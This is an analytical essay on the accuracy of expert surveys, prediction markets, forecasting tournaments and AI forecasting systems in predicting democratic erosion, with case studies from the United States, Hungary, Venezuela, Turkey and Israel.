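People remember these quotations because they were wrong, so they have the same selection problem as the three countries. If political scientists publish 1,000 confident judgements in a decade, each with a 95% chance of being right, about 50 will still be wrong, which gives writers plenty to quote. The same problem applies to the dissenters, who are remembered because they were right. Someone is warning about democracy in almost every country at any given time, so to judge how much credit Kornai or Jenkins deserves, we'd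 need to know how often equally alarmed experts warned about countries that turned out fine.

In 1994 political scientists were warning that the many new democracies might slide back into authoritarian rule. Johansson counts 32 countries that Freedom House rated Free that year but had not rated Free in 1980, and finds that 28 of them were still Free in 2021. The four exceptions were Hungary, Malawi, Bolivia and Benin. An expert who said in 1994 that Hungary would remain free was using a sound rule, that new democracies stay free, which failed in one case out of eight. The warnings can't be scored, because "might slide back" is as compatible with 28 countries staying Free as with ten.

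The score for Huntington's "virtually nil" also depends on what probability he meant. If he meant 1%, his Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1, and if he meant 5%, it is 0.90. But he gave no deadline, so his statement can't quite be graded as a forecast.

### Tetlock's forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with this by collecting forecasts in advance. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and asked them for probabilities. Most questions had three possible answers: something would stay about the same, increase or decrease. The topics included whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup. Tetlock collected more than 82,000 probabilities and kept them all, including the failures.

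*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on the results, reports that the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists forecasting in their own field did no better than well-read people from other fields. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The second group did worst on long-range questions about their own speciality.

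The 15% figure matters most for regime change because it suggests that experts as a group were too quick to rule things out, and that Huntington's well-known error was more than bad luck.

Tetlock later tried to give long-range forecasters a better chance. With Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen, he published *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* in 2023. It examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of them came due in 2022. Nuclear status and borders rarely change, so a forecaster who understands what keeps them stable might hope to predict them decades ahead.

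Specialists beat generalists at forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders as forecasts looked further ahead. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves traces, such as reactors and enrichment plants. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up within five years of the 1988 forecasts, after a political collapse that specialists in borders were no better placed than generalists to foresee. Democratic erosion seems to fall between the two, because it is slow and visible once it has started, as in Hungary, but whether it starts often depends on a single election.

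### 69 bad events in the United States

The best recent evidence about experts on democracy comes from Bright Line Watch's American surveys. The group invited Andrew Little, who with Anne Meng had questioned the falling democracy scores, to grade its experts' forecasts. John Carey, one of the group's directors, called the exercise "a good reality check for us", according to Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025).

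Little and his co-authors began with 82 events from four earlier surveys and kept the 73 that were clearly bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that kills more than ten people. By late 2024 they could say whether 69 of these had happened. An average of 254 experts had forecast each of the 69, for about 17,500 forecasts in all.

The experts gave the events an average probability of about 45%, and 22% happened. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, just before the presidential election, when the average forecast was 44% and only 11% of the events happened. But those events were not independent, so the election result probably made many forecasts look bad at once. Trump won clearly and Kamala Harris conceded, so any event that required Trump to contest a defeat could not happen.

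Individual forecasts were least reliable towards the top of the scale. Events that an expert gave a 40–50% chance happened less than 25% of the time, and those given more than 90% happened 61% of the time. Very low forecasts were about right, whereas Tetlock's experts repeatedly ruled out things that then happened.

The median expert forecast for each event did much better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

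| Median forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | About 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

(The middle row follows from the total, since 22% of 69 is about 15 events.)

The one surprise in the first row was the indictment of Joe Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. Of the three failures in the last row, two concerned what Trump would say during the 2024 vote count. The third was a 2020 forecast that Trump would pre-emptively pardon his lawyer Rudy Giuliani or employees of his company. Trump did pardon Giuliani in November 2025, but that was five years too late for the forecast to count as correct.

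These counts imply that the AUROC of the median forecasts is at least 0.87, whatever the order within each row. That is slightly above V-Forecast's 0.85, though some of these questions were easy to rank because an angry post from Trump was obviously more likely than ten deaths. The experts ranked events well by likelihood, but the probabilities they gave were inaccurate.

### How averaging and correction reduced the error

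This kind of mistake is partly fixable. Little and his co-authors tried two remedies, separately and together, and measured the mean squared error (the Brier score) of each version.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Individual experts, as stated | 0.20 |
| Median expert, as stated | 0.17 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median expert, corrected | 0.10 |

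(The row for 22% is a calculation from the base rate: 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17.)

Combining forecasts helps because experts' individual errors partly cancel. With a simple average, the experts' average score exactly equals the score of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. If three experts say 20%, 40% and 90% and the event does not happen, their scores average 0.34, while their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Using the median works in much the same way. Neither method corrects an error that all the experts share, and nearly all these experts leaned the same way.

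For the second remedy, which addresses the shared error, the analysts fitted a smooth curve that converts experts' probabilities into how often such events happened. The curve leaves forecasts near 100% almost unchanged and lowers those in the middle most. A median of 80% becomes 65%, 70% becomes 41%, 65% becomes 30%, and 50% becomes 14%.

These results look worse against the "always 22%" row than against the usual comparison with 50%. Someone who knew only the base rate would have beaten the typical expert and matched the median one, although nobody knew the base rate beforehand. The corrected forecasts also benefit from hindsight, because the analysts fitted the curve to the same 69 events they used to grade it. The 0.10 therefore measures how well the correction fits those past events, and it would be surprising if new forecasts did quite as well.

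Specialists in American politics exaggerated the risks least, though still by almost 20 percentage points, and had an error below 0.20. Specialists in international relations, political theory and comparative politics did somewhat worse. Respondents from other subfields or from outside political science had errors only slightly below 0.25, as did the quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest. People who had answered ten or more surveys did better than those who had answered one or two.

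This result is more favorable to specialists than Tetlock's, though the comparison is narrower, since nearly everyone in the sample was an academic who follows American politics to some degree. The finding about low ratings also calls for caution, because when only 22% of bad events happen, the people who expect the fewest will tend to score best, whether or not they understand more. If 60% had happened, the same pessimistic experts might have scored best.

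### Did the correction help in Trump's second term?

A similar period may have begun two months later. Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) reports 539 experts' forecasts from November 2024 and applies the correction to them, which is a proper out-of-sample test. The table lists the nine events still open at that point. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) uses the same correction and supplies some of the conversions.

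| Event | Median | Corrected | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department suspends a prosecution over January 6 or the 2020 election | 98% | About 98% | Yes |
| Trump pardons himself | 79% | About 63% | Open |
| Trump administration orders an investigation of Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | About 53% | Yes, read broadly |
| Trump creates a board to review generals for removal | 70% | 41% | Open |
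| Government deports millions of people | 67% | About 34% | Open |
| Trump's appointees use the broadcasting regulator to challenge a licence | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| Government fires tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | About 28% | Yes |
| Senate parliamentarian removed by June 2025 | 50% | 14% | No |
| Trump tries to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | Below 14% | Open |

(Most figures marked "about" are interpolations between the published conversions.)

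Two of the outcomes are easy to judge. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned most of the January 6 defendants and ordered prosecutors to drop the remaining cases. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what a budget bill may contain, was still in her job in July 2025. The outcome on firings is also fairly clear, since agencies dismissed about 25,000 recently hired employees in early 2025. Courts ordered many of them reinstated, but the question was only whether the government would fire them.

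Whether a "leading Democrat" has been investigated takes more judgement to decide. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) lists Trump publicly telling Attorney General Pam Bondi to prosecute his political enemies. The Justice Department then charged Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, and a judge later dismissed the case. James is a prominent Democrat but arguably not a leader of the party. A stricter version of the question covers presidents, vice-presidents, top congressional leaders and the managers of Trump's past impeachments. That version was still open in August 2026, and forecasters gave it a 45% chance of resolving yes by the end of the year, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

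The licence question appears to have resolved yes, because the experts were asked to forecast a challenge, not a revocation. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Disney's ABC network to apply for renewals two to five years before its stations' licences expire. Disney sued in August, alleging "a retaliatory campaign" (CBS News, *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*, 2026), and in October ABC asked a federal judge to stop the review (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*, 2026). Brendan Carr, the Trump appointee who chairs the commission, insists that it has decided nothing about the eight stations (Hearn, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*, 2026).

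On the five settled questions, the median forecasts score 0.11 as the experts stated them and 0.25 after correction. The correction has so far made the forecasts more than twice as bad, and leaving out the disputed question about Democrats barely changes the comparison. The score worsened because of forecasts in the middle of the probability scale. In the data behind the curve, about 1 in 13 events with a median between 50% and 75% happened, while in this set 3 of 6 already have.

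But the comparison is biased in favour of the pessimists. A question that runs until January 2029 can resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline, so scoring only settled questions counts yeses before noes. If none of the four open events happens, the final scores will be about 0.26 for the stated forecasts and 0.22 for the corrected ones (assuming the correction turns 45% into roughly 10%), and the correction will have helped after all.

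Adding up the probabilities gives a check that depends less on timing. The experts' stated forecasts imply that about 6.1 of the nine events will happen, and the corrected ones imply about 3.7. Four have happened with two years still to go, so the corrected total is already slightly too low, but it would take two more events to roughly match the original total. Nine questions are too few to support much stronger conclusions, especially because several are about the same president's attitude to the same institutions.

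The experts also forecast their own future ratings of American democracy. In November 2024, they rated it 67 out of 100 and expected to rate it 53 in 2027. Their rating fell to 53 by April 2025, nearly two years early. By September 2025 they expected 47 in 2027, but their ratings then rose to 60 by July 2026. Bright Line Watch (2026) still described a partial rebound in October, shortly before the midterms. The experts foresaw the decline but not its speed, and then seem to have expected too much further decline, although their rating could still fall that far in 2027.

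### From complacency to alarm

Experts may have underestimated the danger in Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary, then overcorrected with the United States. Some evidence fits this: specialists in comparative politics, who know the foreign cases best, were gloomier about America than specialists in American politics. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, Treisman (2024) points to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. He cites a newspaper columnist who found stories of an American civil war "more imaginable" than stories in which the country ends up basically fine. After Orbán and Erdoğan, an elected leader capturing the state was certainly easier to imagine than in 1995.

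But the evidence that experts were complacent is much weaker than the evidence that they later became alarmed. It consists mainly of quotations that people remember because they proved wrong, whereas the evidence of alarm is a full list of graded forecasts. Nobody surveyed 254 specialists about Hungary in 2009, so we don't know whether their median answer would have been more worried than the textbooks were, or how much expert opinion really moved.

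The experts were also answering different kinds of question. Calling Hungary consolidated is a judgement about a whole regime over an indefinite period, while the American questions concern particular acts by particular dates. A government that weakens democracy will use only a few of the many means available to it, so forecasters can overestimate the probability of nearly every threat on a list and still underestimate the overall danger. Most of the 69 events never happened, yet V-Dem recorded the United States' largest one-year fall in democracy within about a year of the last of those surveys.

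Expert forecasts are hard to correct because their bias has no stable size or direction. Tetlock's experts should have given higher probabilities to events they called impossible. The American experts should have given lower probabilities up to 2024, but lowering their later forecasts by the same amount makes them too low on the questions that have resolved. Their ranking of events looks more reliable than their percentages, at least within one country. It would help to ask the same experts about good and bad events in several countries, with deadlines. Bright Line Watch's four surveys included only nine events that were not clearly bad for democracy, too few to tell whether its experts overestimate threats to democracy or overestimate the chance of any event they are asked about.

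## Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

Forecasters lose money in prediction markets and fall in a public ranking in tournaments when their forecasts are bad, while Bright Line Watch's experts lose nothing. Markets and tournaments also run continuously, so forecasters can update a probability the day news breaks instead of waiting for the next survey. These are good reasons to expect better forecasts, and on average the forecasts are good. But nearly all the evidence comes from events with a clear date, such as elections, and very little from gradual democratic erosion.

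### How a price becomes a probability

Polymarket and Kalshi are the two best-known prediction markets that use real money. A typical contract on either one pays $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. To someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance, the contract is worth 70 cents, so buying it at 60 cents brings an expected profit of 10 cents. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by people who think the event less likely push it down. Most people read a price of 65 cents as a 65% chance.

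That reading is only approximate because, as the Lowy Institute notes, the price is not the average belief of the traders. A trader with $100,000 can move the price much further than one with $100, and nobody else can tell whether a purchase reflects inside information or a rumour on social media.

Prices near zero are the hardest to interpret. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within two years and the contract costs 5 cents. A trader can bet against it by paying 95 cents for the opposite contract, which is worth 97 cents on average. That is a return of only about 2% over two years, so unless the platform pays interest, few people will bother to correct the price. In 2008, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien documented a related pattern, in which markets overvalued underdogs in American elections (Undark, 2026). A few traders can also move a low price a long way. Before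 Israel's election in October 2026, two accounts pushed one contract from 0.7 to 6.65 cents (פרל, *פולימרקט בבחירות בישראל*, 2026).

### How tournaments combine forecasts

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people enter probabilities rather than place bets, and they earn points for accuracy. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The median limits the effect of a few extreme forecasts.

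The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, used a more elaborate method. It competed in a tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies started in September 2011, with roughly 100 to 150 geopolitical questions a year. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability *p* away from 50%. A simple formula for that last step is:

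adjusted probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things. If five people each arrive at 70% from separate evidence, someone with all the evidence would probably be more confident than any of them. But if all five read the same newspaper article, the adjustment makes the forecast overconfident.

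The project put its most accurate volunteers, the superforecasters, into teams. These teams beat the other academic teams and professional analysts with access to classified intelligence, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that small elite crowds were more accurate than larger ones, while markets and team forecasts were about equally accurate, so who is forecasting seems to matter more than which system they use.

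This record is limited evidence about how well regime change can be forecast. Some of the project's questions were about leaders and political systems, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be Syria's president on a given date and whether Turkey would get a new constitution. But the headline results pool those questions with others on subjects such as treaties and currencies. Most deadlines were also less than a year away. Most leaders stay in power over a few months, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored well on questions about them.

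The Turkish question also shows that a correct forecast can miss democratic erosion. Turkey has kept its 1982 constitution, so forecasters who answered no were right. But the government created an executive presidency by amending that constitution in 2017, and by then Turkish democracy had already broken down, according to V-Dem's data.

### Why erosion is hard to put into a contract

Prediction markets came too late to forecast the start of the three erosions. When Venezuelans elected Chávez in 1998, the best-known political market was a small one at the University of Iowa, mainly for American elections. In 2003, the year after the AKP's first victory, the Pentagon tried to set up a market in geopolitical events. Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that it was "quickly killed" after a controversy in Congress. Polymarket opened in 2020,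 ten years after Fidesz won its two-thirds majority.

Large trading volumes came later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a recent rise from millions to billions of dollars a month, with sports making up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Asterisk counts 2,821 markets about risks such as military strikes, epidemics and bank failures on the two platforms, with $3.8 billion in volume. We can therefore grade markets mainly on later turning points in the three countries.

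Even with enough traders, someone has to write the contract. Open Philanthropy gives examples of old forecasts that nobody can score, such as a prediction from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. "Hungary will stop being a democracy" has the same problem. A question writer in 2010 had three main ways to make it precise, and each has a drawback:

- Use a democracy index, such as Freedom House's. Traders would then have been forecasting Freedom House's caution as well as Orbán's conduct.
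- Name a specific act, such as a law that forces judges to retire early. This is easy to check, but the question writer has to guess which of many possible acts the government will choose.
- Ask when the leader will leave office. This is clear and popular with traders, but a leader can leave without any change of regime, and a regime can change while the leader stays.

Even contracts on leaders can go wrong because of their wording. In early 2026 both platforms offered contracts on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" of Iran by certain dates. ECAEF's *Prediction markets as risk barometers?* reports that the platforms worded them around removal from power instead of death, to comply with their own rules. Traders had put more than $54 million into Kalshi's version by the time American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February. A trader who had predicted his death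 still had to read the contract's rules to know whether it would count.

### A 6% event in Venezuela

Shortly before US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, Polymarket's odds that this would happen by the end of the month were as low as 5.5%. Kalshi's traders put the chance that he would leave office before February at 7% (Rogelberg, 2026, *One Polymarket user made more than $400,000 in profits*). The 5.5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.89, close to the worst possible score of 1.

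But one outcome can't show that 5.5% was unreasonable. Suppose we think the chance, given public information, was equally likely to have been 6% or 30%. The capture was five times as likely if the chance was 30%, so our odds should move from even to 5 to 1 in favour of 30%. Someone who already had good reason to trust the market, and started at 20 to 1 in favour of 6%, should still favour 6% by 4 to 1. Maduro staying in office would have been even weaker evidence, moving even odds only to about 1.3 to 1 in favour of 6%. Markets also list thousands of contracts, so some priced at 6% will pay out every year, and those are the ones the news covers.

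The price may have been about right for people without inside information. Rogelberg notes that even top members of Congress did not know about the raid in advance. An insider's purchases could have pushed the price up and warned everyone else, and someone with inside knowledge does appear to have traded. One account, less than a week old, staked more than $30,000 on Maduro's exit and collected $436,760, so it paid about 7 cents for each dollar it collected. Roberts (2026) reports in *Feds charge U.S. Army soldier who made $400,000 from Polymarket bets* that in April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the raid, with using classified information to win $409,881 on 13 bets. If the charges are true, someone who knew the plan could buy at long odds without moving the price enough to warn the public.

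The contract also covered only Maduro's departure, so a trader who bought it as a bet on the end of the regime made money even though the regime has not ended.

### Hungary's 2026 election

The Hungarian odds are easier to follow because the election had a fixed date and pollsters published results throughout the campaign. In January, when polls had Tisza 5 to 10 points ahead, Polymarket's traders gave it a 59% chance of winning (Atlatszo, *Better than polling?*, 2026). Hungary's gambling regulator blocked Polymarket that month. By early March, the price on Magyar becoming prime minister had risen to 63%, according to Hungarian Conservative's *How Orbán’s Opposition Fell for the Polymarket Myth Ahead Hungary’s Election*. Gizińska's *3 days to the election* (2026) compares the independent pollster Medián with Nézőpont, which has links to the Fidesz government. The two disagreed about which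 party was ahead.

| Date | Measure | Tisza or Magyar | Fidesz or Orbán |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Polymarket, election winner | 59% chance | 41% chance |
| January | Polymarket, next prime minister | 54% chance | 45% chance |
| Early March | Polymarket, next prime minister | 63% chance | 36% chance |
| March | Medián poll | 58% of voters | 35% of voters |
| March | Nézőpont poll | 40% of voters | 46% of voters |
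| 12 April | Result | 53% of the list vote, 141 seats | 52 seats |

Medián overestimated Tisza's share by 5 points, and Nézőpont underestimated it by 13. The market odds favoured the correct outcome throughout and moved further towards it over time. The market's Brier score on Magyar becoming prime minister improved from 0.21 in January to 0.14 in March.

The March price looks oddly low beside Medián's February poll, which had Tisza 20 points ahead. Traders may not have known which pollsters to believe. If Tisza had a 95% chance of winning with the independent polls right and a 5% chance with the government-linked polls right, a price of 63% implies about 64% confidence in the independent polls. Traders may also have worried about the electoral system or about whether Fidesz would hand over power, and the price alone doesn't show how much each concern mattered.

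Hungarian Conservative argued that a few very large traders were distorting the odds, and that many of the others were foreigners who relied on Western media. Atlatszo, a Hungarian investigative outlet, objected more specifically that foreign traders might not realise how strongly the district boundaries favoured Fidesz, which could have won a majority of seats while losing the popular vote by several points. The concern was sensible, but Tisza's lead was too large for it to matter.

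Both outlets cited misses elsewhere in Europe in 2025. Karol Nawrocki, who won Poland's presidential election, was priced below 30% just hours before the vote. In Romania, traders favoured George Simion until election day, but Nicușor Dan won with 53.6%. D66, which came first in the Dutch election, was at 8.5% the day before. Critics picked these cases because they were bad misses, and Atlatszo also lists five European elections in which the favourite in both the markets and the polls won.

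Prediction markets may have been wrong again about Israel's October 2026 election. Before voting began, traders gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%, but the first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead, according to IsraelInfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* (2026). The main contract had attracted more than $70 million, so a large market does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

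Verbal forecasts are even harder to grade than market prices. Three days before the Hungarian vote, Gizińska rated the probability of an ordinary Tisza majority as "high", an ordinary Fidesz majority as "medium-high" and a two-thirds Tisza majority as "medium-low". Only one of these could happen, so "high" and "medium-high" could not both mean more than 50%. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, and "medium-low" might have meant anything from 10% to 30%.

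### Turkey's 2023 election

Reliable market prices for Turkey's 2023 presidential election are much harder to find, so the market forecasts can't be scored. But the election shows why the date of a forecast matters. Before the first round on 14 May, most polls had the opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, ahead of Erdoğan. Erdoğan then won 49.5% of the vote to Kılıçdaroğlu's 44.9%, and won the runoff two weeks later with 52%.

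A forecaster who followed the polls would have backed the wrong candidate before the first round. By the runoff, Erdoğan needed only about half a percentage point more than his first-round share, so even a crude forecaster would have made him the favourite. Grading a market on its final price therefore tests it on the easier question. Averaging the Brier score over every day the market was open avoids this, but gives a lot of weight to the early months, when few people are trading.

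A contract on the winner would also have provided little information about democratic erosion. It would have paid out on an Erdoğan victory whether or not the campaign was fair, and traders who expected the government to win by using its control of the media had good reason to buy it.

### One million forecasts

A very large sample of forecasts can help show how accurate markets are in a way that individual cases can't. In a 2026 study in *PNAS*, the psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. The forecasts spanned ten years and twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years.

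The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that they were so after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy improved after that mostly because people got better at telling which events would happen. An early draft, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published summary, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is more cautious and warns that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events.

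Forecasts were systematically wrong in some of the areas that matter most here. They were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for election-related events. The Maduro contract belongs to the first group, so the usual error would have suggested that its 6% probability was too high. A forecaster who lowered it for that reason would have done slightly worse.

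The first-quarter result doesn't show that anyone can forecast far ahead, because a quarter of the way through an eight-week contract, the deadline is only six weeks away. Hungary's move from a two-thirds majority in 2010 to electoral autocracy in 2018 took far longer than nearly all contracts last.

Good average calibration can also hide large relative errors at low probabilities. If events priced at 5% happen 3% of the time, the price overstates the risk by two thirds, but the gap of two percentage points would barely show on a graph. Detecting it would take at least several hundred independent contracts. There are far fewer contracts on regime change, and many overlap. For example, contracts on the same leader leaving by January and by March depend on much the same events.

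Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to using calibration as the main test, because a market that gave every team a 50% chance in a sport without draws would pass it and tell us nothing. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is made up of three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − separation + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Separation, which statisticians call resolution, measures how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

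Suppose that 200 of 1,000 events happen. A forecaster who says 20% for every event is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and scores 0.16. Another forecaster says 60% for 200 events, of which 120 happen, and 10% for the other 800, of which 80 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.12, because the forecasts separate the events into two groups with very different risks.

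When Decker compared Brier scores, prediction markets consistently beat every alternative except sports-betting markets. The alternatives included ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. This is encouraging for geopolitical forecasting, but ViEWS forecasts war rather than regime change, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison against V-Forecast. Decker also found that larger markets were not systematically more accurate, and that adding money to a market did not improve its accuracy in the short run.

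Others have reached less favourable conclusions. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined about 2,500 markets and found Polymarket the least accurate platform and Kalshi the second least accurate, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. In another comparison, described by Advisor Perspectives, teams of superforecasters had better Brier scores than Polymarket's prices. Buying whenever the superforecasters' probability was above the price and selling whenever it was below would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar contracts, or about 7 cents each.

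These findings are compatible with the *PNAS* results, because prices can be right on average even if a small group of skilled people knows which are too high and which are too low.

### The U.S. Democracy Threat Index

Bright Line Watch and Metaculus have made the most direct attempt to turn democratic erosion into forecastable questions. Their U.S. Democracy Threat Index, launched on 11 December 2025, consists of 39 questions about specific events in the United States. Forecasters estimate the probability of each event for 2025–2026 and again for 2027–2028. The index is the average probability across the questions (Metaculus, *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, 2025). An average of 40% means that forecasters expect about 16 of the 39 events to happen, whether or not the events are independent.

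Bright Line Watch bases its questions on a list of democratic principles. For example, one question under the principle that the executive must stay within constitutional limits is whether an official will direct federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order. Another is whether the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket will both show more than a 20% chance that a major party nominates a former president who has already won two elections.

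This approach addresses several problems with contracts, since each event has a deadline and written rules, and the index can rise before any of the events happens. But it gives equal weight to very different events. Candidates skipping debates could raise the index as much as courts blocking the certification of an election.

The choice of questions has also drawn criticism. One commenter on the launch announcement accused left-wing academics of listing things that the Trump administration might do and leaving out questions that would reflect badly on Democrats. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch has criticised Biden harshly too, and that its experts' ratings were quite stable during Trump's first term. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* gives the more specific example of a question that counts spending on a cryptocurrency linked to the president as a possible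 bribe, a method that so far only Republicans have used. The question may simply reflect where the corruption is, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it does.

Astral Codex Ten also questions the scores for 2021 to 2024, which the organisers calculated afterwards. The question writers had the threats of 2025 in mind, which alone could make earlier years look better. Forecasts for 2027–2028, which don't have this problem, fell from an average of 47% in late 2025 to 39% later.

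#### What had happened by August 2026

According to Bright Line Watch, the index for 2025–2026 contained 37 events on 11 August, and 11 of them had already happened. Four of the 11 had happened before the launch, so only the other seven could test the forecasters. Five of those seven were the events to which forecasters had given the highest probabilities, which is a good result.

Forecasters had given the other two only 7% and 13%. The 7% was for a senior military leader joining an election campaign or taking a civilian executive position. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, met the written criteria when she filed on 20 January 2026 to run for Congress, less than six months after leaving active duty. The 13% was for a cabinet agency awarding a benefit worth $100 million to a firm that had spent $1 million on a group linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security had awarded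 a contract worth that much to GEO Group, a prison company, after the firm gave $1 million to a pro-Trump fundraising group.

In both cases the qualifying facts were already public, and the forecasters seem to have erred more by overlooking them than by misjudging the future. One question in the index had only 86 forecasters, and the whole project has $10,000 in prizes, so few people have much reason to search through government contracts.

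It is too early to score the forecasts fully because most questions can't resolve no until their deadline, 31 December. The experts' forecasts for Trump's second term have the same problem. Forecasts should also fall as the deadline approaches. If the hazard is constant, a 20% chance over twelve months becomes about 7% when four months remain (1 − 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 0.07). Bright Line Watch adjusted for this and found that most of the forecasts had been fairly stable since January. The main exception was a rise in the forecast chance that the Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a high-profile opponent of the president.

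#### Experts, the crowd and AI systems

Bright Line Watch also compared forecasts from the Metaculus crowd with forecasts from its own experts, corrected for the experts' past pessimism, and from three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

| Event | Period | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department investigates or prosecutes a high-profile opponent | 2027–2028 | 46–61% |
| Officials direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–2028 | Crowd 45%; experts and AI systems 11–24% |
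| Two or more losing candidates for governor or senator refuse to concede | 2026 election | Experts 14%; crowd 17%; AI systems 26–42% |
| Government charges a journalist under the Espionage Act | 2027–2028 | 13–30% |
| President suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 2027–2028 | 4–11% |
| Nominee for statewide office blocked or removed from the ballot | 2025–2026 | 2–5% |

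(A single range covers all the forecasters.)

No group was consistently the most pessimistic. The crowd was less pessimistic than the AI systems about concessions but more pessimistic about court orders. It also expected Bright Line Watch's experts to rate American democracy at 51 out of 100 at the end of 2026, while Mantic and FutureSearch each expected 56.

AI systems found the two overlooked events. Preseen and FutureSearch gave the military question 100% and 99% because they had found Lacore's candidacy, while Mantic gave it 24%. FutureSearch cited the GEO Group contract and gave that question 92%. Metaculus then resolved both questions as yes. Evidence from the AI systems also led Metaculus to annul a question about company mergers that had faulty criteria.

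But in four other cases, Preseen or FutureSearch gave a high probability because it interpreted the evidence in a way that Bright Line Watch did not accept. For example, Preseen put the chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics at 98%, while the crowd put it at 3%. The seven cases included two confirmed events and one faulty question, which is a useful rate for a search tool because a person can check seven claims in an afternoon. But the four rejected forecasts may turn out to be badly overconfident.

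Most of the disagreement between the crowd and the AI forecasts was about whether something had already happened. The correlation between the crowd and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 2027–2028, when nothing could have happened yet. Part of the agreement on 2027–2028 arises because both groups expect events that happened in 2025–2026 to happen again. On questions that had not yet resolved yes, the correlation was 0.65.

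Nearly all these questions are about attempts, but the damage depends on whether an attempt succeeds. Bright Line Watch asked its experts what would follow if each of the six events in the table happened. If the Justice Department announced a case against a high-profile Democrat, they estimated a 79% chance of charges but only a 7% chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of charges gives 39% for the experts, 34% for Preseen and 36% for FutureSearch. Forecasters who report only the chance of an attempt could make a failed attempt look as serious as a successful one.

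### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become about as accurate as skilled people on short-range questions. In tournaments between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, the AI team was 20 points per question behind in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). People still took the top four individual places. Choosing only the ten best systems also helped the AI team, because a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

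AI systems have also done well in other tournaments. In August 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Some developers also report large trading profits. One told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*).

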